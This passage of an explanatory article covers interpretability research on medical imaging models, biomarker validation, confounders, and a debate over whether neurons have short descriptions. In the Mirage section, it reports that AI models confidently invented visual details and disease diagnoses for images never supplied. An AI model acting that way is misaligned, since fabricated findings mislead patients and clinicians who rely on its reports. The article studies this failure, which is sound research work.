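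GPT-4o described 16,299 of the 16,384 features. A language model then used each description to pick out the examples that activated the feature. Each description's score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), the same formula as DAFI's input score, where *P* is the share of the chosen examples that activated the feature and *R* is the share of the activating examples that the model chose. If the model chose 100 examples, including 60 of the 80 that activated the feature, *P* would be 0.6, *R* would be 0.75 and the score would be 0.67. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

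Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The good descriptions covered chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta and the use of the word "however" in reports. The poor ones were often generic, and 17 features shared the same description about comparing current and earlier images. *R* was consistently higher than *P*, which means the descriptions tended to be too broad, as Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2.

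Some features in that 46% may still be nameable. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text that MAIRA-2 had processed, because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models read X-rays. GPT-4o therefore could not correctly describe a feature that responded to something visible in an X-ray but not mentioned in the text.

### Features matched to experts' markings

Researchers can check whether a feature is active in areas that experts have marked, which avoids relying on an unreliable namer. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, did this for Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. For suspicious calcifications, Nakka took the ten features with the highest average activation and displayed them on example mammograms. Seven were strongly active inside the marked areas. In several tests, keeping as few as ten features per class left the classifier's AUC nearly unchanged.

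Feature 15,699 responded to the background in images with and without calcifications. Nakka interprets this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on irrelevant information. But a feature active in both groups may not help the classifier tell them apart, and Nakka does not report testing whether removing only this feature changed the predictions.

A prostate cancer study removed features. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, scoring cancerous patterns from 3 to 5, with 5 the most abnormal. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of UNI2-h, a pathology model. They then trained it further on 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like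 holes. This training favoured small sets of features that predicted the outlines. It gave names to 69 features and left the other 1,979 unnamed.

The names describe what the features learned to detect during the extra training, so they do not show what the features responded to before it. Without further training, the cribriform features also detected cribriform glands in samples from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.849.

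Zafeiriou and colleagues then set the named features to zero before they reached the grading network and counted how many of its predictions of each pattern disappeared. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features of the same size and similar activity. These are the results for 100 test slides:

| Pattern | Features removed | Change after removing named features | Change after removing random sets |
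|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is stronger evidence than the expert names for mammogram neurons, because it shows that the network uses the named features. It also shows that much of what the network uses to recognise pattern 4 has not been named. Some of that may be familiar to pathologists. For example, one type of pattern 4 gland appeared in too few outlines to get its own set of features. The number of features still to be checked can be much larger. *SCALE* (2026) also uses UNI2-h, and treats all 12,288 features of its autoencoder as candidate tissue patterns.

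Experts can disagree about what a model represents. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, generated images that strongly activated each output of a tissue classifier and asked four pathologists to label them. Images of distinct tissues kept recognisable features, but the pathologists' labels varied more for cancers that resemble each other. On every measure of accuracy and agreement, the pathologists did better with real tissue images than with generated ones. An expert may therefore fail to name a generated image because the image is poor, rather than because it shows a new pattern.

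### Macular degeneration as a continuum

A model may not divide a disease into the stages that doctors use, even when all the signs of the disease have names. Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) studied age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages the centre of the retina, in *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*. Doctors score the severity of AMD from 0 to 5, based on both eyes. The researchers ran 3,931 pairs of retinal photographs through RET-CLIP, a model trained on such photographs and their reports, and recorded 512 numbers for each eye.

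They averaged the numbers for each severity score and measured the distance between the averages, using the angle between them:

$$d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = 1-\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The distance was 0.005 between scores 0 and 1, 0.024 between scores 4 and 5, and 0.127 between scores 0 and 5. Healthy eyes and advanced disease were at opposite ends, and the stages between them overlapped.

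Classifiers that used these numbers separated healthy eyes from eyes with AMD with a balanced accuracy of 0.844, where guessing gives 0.5. With six possible scores, the best classifier reached 0.446, where guessing gives 0.167. One classifier got scores 1, 2 and 3 right less than 15% of the time. RET-CLIP may have captured a gradual disease accurately, but it may also be missing details that distinguish the middle stages. Classifiers that other researchers trained specifically for this task have done better.

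Fineschi and colleagues also examined the individual numbers that most affected the classifiers' decisions. They did not use a sparse autoencoder, so each number may mix several features. Most of the numbers were associated with known signs, such as changes in pigment or the size of drusen, the yellowish deposits typical of AMD. One of them, number 440 from the right eye, was not associated with any recorded sign, and the researchers did not investigate it further. It might reflect a sign that nobody recorded, a combination of several signs, or differences in image quality, which they did not assess.

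### A feature that changes the diagnosis

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used sparse features to explain why medical vision-language models sometimes change their answer when a question about the same X-ray is reworded, for example from "pneumothorax" to its synonym "collapsed lung". Across nine models, this happened for 3% to 37% of rewordings.

The researchers collected 158 clear cases from MedGemma 4B, the smaller version of MedGemma, and compared the activations of 16,384 features before and after the rewording. Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most. To find out what it responded to, they kept the X-ray the same and varied the question.

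| Question | Activation of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| Is there radiographic evidence of X? | 342 |
| Any evidence of X here? | 68 |
| Is cardiomegaly present? | 312 |
| Big heart? | 23 |

They concluded that the feature responds to formal language. The word "evidence" alone does not explain the pattern, because it appears in questions with both high and low activations. Length does not explain it either, since "Can you see X?" produced a low activation and the shorter "Is X present?" a high one. When the feature was active, the model was less likely to answer "yes".

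To test whether the feature caused the changed answers, the researchers subtracted its contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{reworded}}-\Delta f\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here **x** is the model's activations, Δ*f* is the change in the feature's activation after the rewording, and **d** is the feature's direction. On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the gap between "yes" and "no", but it restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases. For example, if "yes" leads by 1 point for the original question and trails by 2 after the rewording, undoing 45% of this 3-point shift still leaves "yes" behind by 0.65, so the answer remains "no".

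In a larger test, switching the feature off for every question cut the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect. This is good evidence that something in the wording of a question, unrelated to the X-ray, was influencing the diagnosis. But the feature explains only part of the problem, and Sadanandan and Behzadan studied only one layer of one model.

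### Whether the namer uses the images

The same study raises a problem for work that relies on MedGemma to name features. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with plain grey images and asked whether a particular finding was present. MedGemma 27B, the version that Wesp and colleagues used, gave the same answer as it had for the original X-ray 85% of the time. Showing it another patient's X-ray changed only 19.6% of its answers. Some answers should stay the same when the patient changes, since both patients can lack a finding, but a grey image contains no evidence about whether a finding is present.

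Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found a more striking version of this in general-purpose models. They asked 200 questions about images without supplying any. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of instructions commonly used in benchmarks, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

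The invented details were often signs of disease. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and skin photographs without supplying the images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal results and refusals combined. If a model with this tendency were used to name features, it might name one after a disease when the feature responds to a scanner artefact or to something that has no name.

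Good test scores do not rule this out. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. The model learned to exploit patterns in the questions. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

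The researchers did not test MedGemma. The naming studies also have some protection against this problem. A judge that ignored the images would have little basis for choosing the right description from five, so average ranks of 1.26 and 1.48 suggest that the judge used the images. The sorting test of Renzulli and colleagues has similar protection because the description is the same for every X-ray and only the images differ.

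These tests show much less about how well MedGemma names features. Wesp and colleagues told it the type of scan and the part of the body, so it could have written "CT of the abdomen" without looking at the images. The judge would then have matched this description to the images correctly. Researchers could check for this by asking MedGemma to write descriptions from those details alone and seeing whether they score just as well.

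A description can also pass because part of it is right. One MedSAE description mentions dense lung tissue in the right upper lobe "with possible cavitation", meaning a hollow space. It scored 77%, but MedGemma could have sorted the X-rays by the dense tissue alone, even if the cavity was invented. MedGemma names the features and also judges the names, so if it mistakes a pacemaker wire for a chest tube the first time, it may do so again the second time. Both groups of researchers say medical experts still need to check the results.

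### Interpretability agents for medical images

No published study appears to have used an interpretability agent to investigate the neurons or features of a medical imaging model. The closest is *AURA* (2025), an agent that explains chest X-rays. It chooses among tools that detect disease, outline parts of an image, write reports and make counterfactual images. But it doesn't explain what a feature inside a network responds to.

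*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes the successor to MAIA, which tests its conclusions by measuring the model's response to new images with and without the proposed attribute. If the responses don't differ as expected, the conclusion is probably wrong. This check would be useful in medicine, but the paper's examples involve everyday things such as vases and suits. For a mammogram, the agent would need to add or remove a calcification without changing anything else. MAIA sometimes mistook failed edits of ordinary photographs for facts about a neuron, and such failures would be harder to notice in a mammogram.

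## Telling a new biological sign from an accident of the data

StylEx suggested that a paler eyelid margin goes with high blood sugar, but altered images can't show that this is true of patients. Medical researchers already have a procedure for testing such suggestions. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* describes how they traditionally establish an imaging biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or of some other characteristic of the patient. They form a hypothesis from experience or theory and then test it in an experiment designed for the purpose, for instance by checking whether the sign is linked to what later happens to patients. A neural network can supply the hypothesis, but researchers still have to do the rest:

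1. measure the feature in real images, without using the network that suggested it
2. check that the difference also appears in new patients
3. rule out confounders
4. work out how much of the network's performance the feature accounts for
5. find the mechanism that links the feature to the body.

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, men and women may really differ in a feature that the network never uses. A network may also depend heavily on a feature that has no biological link to the label.

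### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

The heatmaps of Poplin and colleagues showed roughly where in a retinal photograph a network finds evidence of sex, but not what that evidence is. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for specific differences between male and female retinas. The group, led by Ipek Oruc at the University of British Columbia, trained its own classifier on about 3,300 photographs, leaving out eyes with signs of disease so that the classifier could not use differences in how often men and women get eye diseases. Its AUC was 0.728 on held-back photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.658 on photographs from a public collection. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

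The researchers then looked at heatmaps and at photographs that a program had altered to maximise the classifier's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like shapes that resembled blood vessels, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper. Delavari and colleagues used these pictures only as inspiration. They turned two general impressions, that the vessels and the optic disc are more prominent in men, into 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the ring around the optic disc is darker in men".

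The researchers made the measurements without the sex classifier. An ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the optic disc, and a separate network traced the blood vessels. Software converted the traced vessels into a diagram of branches and nodes, the points where branches meet or end. Where necessary, the researchers divided measurements by the distance between the optic disc and the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, to correct for the camera's field of view.

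When researchers test 14 hypotheses, at least one could easily succeed by luck. Researchers usually accept a difference if its *p*-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same. If men and women did not differ in any of 14 independent measurements, the chance that at least one would meet this standard is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

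Delavari and colleagues therefore used two new sets of photographs. They tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 images. Ten had a *p*-value below 0.05, and they retested nine of them on another 400 images, leaving out one about vessels around the fovea. They adjusted the *p*-values from the second set with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies the smallest of nine *p*-values by 9, the next by 9/2, the next by 9/3 and so on, with a small correction to keep them in order.

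The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's *d*, the measure that FeatureFinder used, for the difference between men and women.

| Measurement | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 new images | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Brightness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
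| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Area covered by vessels, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Area covered by vessels, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |

Five of the differences appeared again in the second set. Men had more nodes and branches, longer vessels, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc. Every effect was smaller in the second set, as usually happens when researchers pick the most promising results from a small sample. Without the second set, the study might have reported four other differences that were probably not real.

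The five results overlap, since a retina with more branches will usually also have more nodes and a greater total length of vessels. The last two, vessel length and vessel coverage, passed the significance threshold only narrowly. The published figures match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and both measures would have missed the threshold with two-sided tests. The 500 images also appear to come from 367 patients. Two photographs of the same person are not independent evidence, so the true *p*-values are probably somewhat higher.

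The darker ring has some support from a different research group. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises earlier work on retinal photographs of young adults, which used features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, which fits with a brighter ring. Women also had a more oval optic disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. Together, the measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779. Delavari and colleagues object that this group tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the results may be due to chance.

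### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues tested whether ophthalmologists could tell male from female retinas, which Poplin and colleagues had not measured. They showed 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each pair with one male and one female retina, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images, and asked them to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither of which differs significantly from guessing.

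Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training. They saw descriptions and pictures of the differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. In a second test without feedback, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this result to an earlier study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices caught up with professionals after somebody explained what to look for.

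A test with pairs measures the same thing as an AUC, so people's scores can be compared directly with the classifier's. On photographs from Vancouver, people scored 0.66 and the classifier scored 0.73, so people learned to do most of what this classifier could do. They still scored far below Poplin and colleagues' network, which reached 0.97 but had hundreds of times as much training data.

It is less certain that people used the five differences. With an effect size of 0.30, a randomly chosen man has more vessel nodes than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time, even when a computer counts them. People may have combined several of the differences, or picked up other cues from the feedback. A group that received feedback without the descriptions would have helped to distinguish these explanations. According to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Oruc takes the remaining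 errors as a sign that more differences are left to find. Her group is now looking for retinal signs of stroke and dementia risk.

### Checking for confounders

Researchers can rule out a confounder by comparing groups that are alike in it. In a follow-up study, Oruc's group trained networks to predict sex from the retinas of people with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* reports that the men and women were matched for age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and HbA1c. The networks still predicted sex, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that the disease may look different in men and women. However, researchers can match patients only for things that somebody recorded, so other confounders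 could remain.

Another approach is to vary the confounder and see how the predictions change. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos from two health systems and models that predicted age, race and sex.

Researchers can also test the model separately within each group of patients. Banerjee and colleagues had found that body mass index alone predicts race poorly. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the journal version of their study, adds that networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 at predicting race from X-rays within each range of body mass index. Body mass index therefore can't explain much of the result.

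Good results at a new hospital do not rule out a confounder, because the same confounder may be present there. In an experiment with photographs of skin lesions, researchers selected training images in which melanoma was more common in one sex, and test images from other hospitals in which it was more common in the other. With a twofold difference in odds each way, the classifiers' AUC fell by 6%. With the most extreme differences, the classifiers did worse than chance. The size and direction of the relationship between sex and melanoma also varied between hospitals in the original collection, so such a reversal could happen without deliberate selection.

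A cue can be biological and still be the wrong one. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer. Researchers tested models that predict genetic changes in a tumour from microscope images. Some bowel cancers have microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. Mutations in a gene called BRAF often occur in the same tumours, so a model can predict the mutation by detecting the instability.

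Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the instability, and 12 of them also have the BRAF mutation, compared with only 4 of the other 80. A model that detects the instability perfectly and nothing else predicts the mutation with an AUC of 0.83. Within each group, however, it gives everyone the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5. The Warwick researchers found the same kind of problem in real models. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at tumours with the instability, or only at high-grade breast cancers.

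The models also added little to what doctors already knew. On some tasks they scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions based on tumour grade alone, which pathologists assess anyway.

### A mutation that the model could not see

The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University tested a similar claim more directly. Earlier papers had reported that neural networks could identify cancer mutations in ordinary tissue slides, which pathologists can't do by eye. If that was true, the slides contained a visual sign that no person had noticed.

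The networks in the earlier papers were trained on whole slides. A slide labelled "mutated" contains many things besides mutated cells, any of which could help a network predict the label. The Brown researchers therefore needed to know which cells on a slide carried the mutation. They used a laser to cut small clusters of cells from lung cancer samples and tested each cluster for mutations in KRAS, a gene involved in about 20% of lung cancers. They then had their model classify the clusters on a slide one by one.

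On ordinary slides, the model predicted the mutation from signs of inflammation, and it was often wrong. Inflammation is weakly associated with the mutation, so the model classified most slides correctly, but tissue can become inflamed for many reasons unrelated to cancer. The model correctly classified one slide as free of the mutation, for example, but wrongly labelled some of its cells as mutated.

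A heatmap might have highlighted the inflamed areas, and a researcher could have mistaken them for visible signs of the mutation. The laser experiment could reveal the mistake because it gave the right answer for each cluster independently of the image.

KRAS mutations may still affect how tissue looks, despite this result. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* reports that bowel tumours with the mutation often have glands of a different shape. The review also reports an AUC of only about 0.60 for KRAS in one study, and a drop in performance in another when researchers used the model at a hospital in Seoul. In pancreatic cancer, the best models in *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations* had an AUC above 0.70 at a new hospital. A weak visible sign may well exist, but without something like the laser test, nobody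 can tell whether these models detect the mutation or something that tends to accompany it.

Even very accurate models need this check. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* considers predictions of microsatellite instability and BRAF mutations from slides good enough for clinical use, but not predictions of KRAS mutations. In 30 studies of microsatellite instability, models had a combined AUC of 0.94. If a BRAF model mainly detects this instability, though, its predictions are least useful when a doctor already knows that the tumour has it.

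### Removal via balancing

A classifier can use a real feature and still get most of its performance from something else. A method called removal via balancing estimates how much of the performance a feature accounts for. The researchers who ran the melanoma experiment developed it for classifiers that predict a patient's sex from magnified photographs of skin lesions.

Suppose men's photographs show hair more often than women's. Erasing the hair from every image could introduce new artefacts. The method instead changes how much each test image counts, until hair is equally common in both sexes. The weight of image *i* is

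$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(Y = y_i \mid a_i)}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the patient's sex, *a*ᵢ describes the feature in that image, and *P* is the estimated probability of that sex given the feature. For example, 60 of 100 test images show hair, 45 from men and 15 from women. The other 40 show none, 10 from men and 30 from women. A man's image with hair gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and a woman's gets 1/0.25, or 4. The 45 men and the 15 women now both count as 60. The same calculation makes the men and women without hair both count as 40, so hair no longer helps to predict sex.

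The researchers then recalculate the classifier's AUC with these weights and compare the fall with the largest possible fall, which is down to guessing:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{balanced}}}{\text{AUC} - 0.5}$$

If a hypothetical classifier's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.65 when researchers balance some features across its test images, those features account for 0.15/0.30, or 50%, of its performance above chance (an AUC of 0.50). The remaining 0.15 above chance is not explained by the features they balanced.

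In the real study, classifiers trained to predict sex from 45,924 skin images had an average AUC of 0.782 on 23,461 images from other hospitals. To find candidate features, the researchers sorted images into 20 groups by visual similarity and compared the group the classifier scored as most male with the one it scored as most female. The obvious difference was hair, which GPT-4 also identified when given the two groups. The researchers then made hair equally common in the training images of both sexes, trained a new classifier, and repeated the comparison. This time the difference was small stickers that doctors use to mark the skin.

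They also generated 1,000 pairs of altered images and noted changes that appeared repeatedly in the same direction, which a dermatologist confirmed. The final list had seven features: hair, age, redness, pigmentation, stickers, rulers and the gel doctors put on the skin before taking the photograph.

Together, the seven factors explained about 44% of the classifiers' above-chance performance, equivalent to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.66. Hair alone explained about 37% and, unlike rulers, has an ordinary biological explanation. Age, redness and rulers each explained a little, and the others almost nothing. Only two test images contained stickers, so the classifiers may still rely on stickers in other images.

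The 44% is an estimate and could be wrong in either direction. Balancing one feature also partly removes the effect of anything correlated with it. If hairy skin is more common at a particular hospital, the method attributes some of the effect of that hospital's camera to hair. The remaining 56% may also include effects of features on the list. The researchers labelled 1,000 images by hand for each feature and trained other classifiers to label the rest, so some labels are wrong, and a yes-or-no label for hair doesn't record its amount or thickness. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how much a classifier depends on features without names.

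The researchers have since extended the method to networks that predict race from chest X-rays. Overall brightness would be a good candidate to balance in those X-rays, because a program given only the number of pixels of each shade of grey could predict patients' self-reported race with an AUC of about 0.77. This doesn't show that the much more accurate image networks use the same information, but balancing brightness could help to find out whether they do.

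### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Outside medical imaging, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) shows how far researchers can get with a feature from inside a network before they know the mechanism. It studies Pleiades, a model from Prima Mente with 7 billion weights that processes cell-free DNA, the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease. The patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex.

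Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, so the researchers expected the model, Pleiades, to rely mainly on methylation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer but had not systematically studied it in Alzheimer's.

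Fragment length is easy to measure without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people. To reduce the risk of chance results, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the 11 measurements chosen at least 90% of the time. They combined these in a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability.

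They tested it on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

| Information used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but the confidence intervals are very wide. Its AUC interval runs from near chance to near perfect, and overlaps the others so much that 25 people are too few to tell which kind of information is best.

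The classifier did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it probably does not respond to brain disease in general. But an artefact of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected might also be absent from the Parkinson's samples. Blood handling is one possible confounder, because white blood cells that break open in a stored sample release their own DNA. The researchers tried to limit such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths between people. The classifier also worked on a separate group, which is further evidence against a simple artefact.

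The mechanism is still a guess. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools, which protect it from being cut, and many of the 11 measurements concern fragments shorter than the stretch around one spool. The researchers suggest that the disease disturbs this packaging and produces these shorter fragments. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might instead be correlated with a confounder, and that only laboratory experiments can establish the biology. It presents the method mainly as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first, and says that tests on larger groups are under way.

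### How far proposed imaging signs have got

Other methods look for signs without first training a classifier to predict a diagnosis. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images* (2024) describes a network that grouped cross-sectional scans of the retina by similarity, which yielded proposed signs of macular degeneration that established grading systems do not include. Anomaly detection learns what healthy retinas look like and flags anything unusual. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that it can find established signs without being trained on them, but that it works better on those with strong contrast and clear outlines. It is worse at finding faint abnormalities, which are the ones doctors are most likely to have missed.

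Hair is the only sign below with an estimate of how much of a classifier's performance it explains, and people already knew that men tend to be hairier. None of the possible new signs has a confirmed mechanism.

| Proposed sign | Studied by | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| More hair in men's skin photographs | Developers of removal via balancing | Measured; tested on images from other hospitals; explains about 37% of above-chance performance; known biological cause |
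| Darker ring around the optic disc in men | Delavari and colleagues | Measured without the classifier; confirmed on new images from the same hospital; fits another group's colour measurements |
| More branched and longer retinal vessels in men | Delavari and colleagues | Measured without the classifier; confirmed on new images from the same hospital, though vessel length only narrowly |
| Differences between men and women in diabetic retinopathy | *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* | Networks predict sex in groups matched for four possible confounders |
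| More visible choroid in men's retinas | Lang and colleagues | Proposed from altered images; not measured in patients |
| Paler eyelid margin with high HbA1c | Lang and colleagues | Proposed from altered images; not measured in patients; experts suggested a possible mechanism |
| Additional signs of macular degeneration | *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images* | Proposed from groups of similar scans |
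| Whatever reveals race in chest X-rays | *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* | Networks work at other hospitals; several confounders tested and too weak; no specific sign confirmed |
| Visible effect of KRAS mutations in lung cancer | Carney Institute for Brain Science | Failed when researchers tested clusters of cells separately; the model had relied on inflammation |

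## Can every part of a network be described?

Many parts of the networks examined so far have no good description. In MAIRA-2's autoencoder, 46% of GPT-4o's feature descriptions scored no better than guesses, and OpenAI's 2023 project failed to find good descriptions for the vast majority of GPT-2's neurons. Either many parts of a network have no short description, or the tools weren't good enough to find one.

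On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a short description, and that weak tools and flaws in early networks had hidden this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata started OpenAI's GPT-2 project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the best-known polysemantic neuron. He now works at Goodfire.

### One shape behind cats and cars

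Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the images that activate it before he asked what one thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in a car's front seen at an angle.

Cammarata also found that the neuron responds to things that are neither cats nor cars. According to the Hindustan Times, it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata qualified the claim in a revision of 30 October, which says that the neuron does still detect cats and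 cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

*I Can See Everything* quotes a passage in which Cammarata counts more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns. On this view, some neurons seemed to have no name because researchers were looking for objects when the neurons were detecting shapes.

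He gives similar examples from language models. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to random-looking strings in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and when he decoded them he found "pr" words. Another neuron tracked a feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for that feeling, but most people would understand this short description.

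### Recursive generalisation

Some neurons respond to things that share no single property. Cammarata attributes most of these to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

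Superposition would produce a different pattern, because any features that rarely occur together could share a neuron. Knowing one of the neuron's meanings would then be almost no help in finding the rest. With recursive generalisation, each new response is related to an earlier one, so a researcher who knows the first can look for the second among related features.

It may not be possible to tell from the finished neuron which of the two happened. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" could easily conclude that the neuron was an arbitrary mixture. Copies of the network saved during training should show the difference, because under recursive generalisation "diy" should come before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports finding this kind of growth everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and these too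 had spread to neighbouring features.

### What the percentages count

The dispute is partly about a jump from 1.7% to about 90%. These are the main figures:

| Network | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% | All 307,200 neurons; those that counted as interpretable on OpenAI's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% | A random sample of 500 neurons; those with just one main meaning |
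| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | About 90% | Neuron poles; those with one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| InceptionV1 with an improved architecture | 99–100% | Neurons in the last layer; those that are easily interpretable |

GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, and Qwen3-32B is a much newer language model from Alibaba. In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of the poles have two related functions, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2–4% of the poles.

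A pole is a neuron's positive or negative side. Neurons in many recent language models calculate their activation by multiplying two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **x** is the neuron's input, and **g** and **u** are two learned sets of weights. If **g**·**x** is 3, the first factor is about 2.9, and the neuron is active. The activation is then 5.7 if **u**·**x** is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. The neuron can therefore respond strongly in two directions, or poles, which can mean different things. A neuron with one clear job at each pole counts as two successes, although it has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one job in only 81% of neurons. GPT-2's neurons use a different formula, in which activations hardly go below zero,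 so this complication barely affects them.

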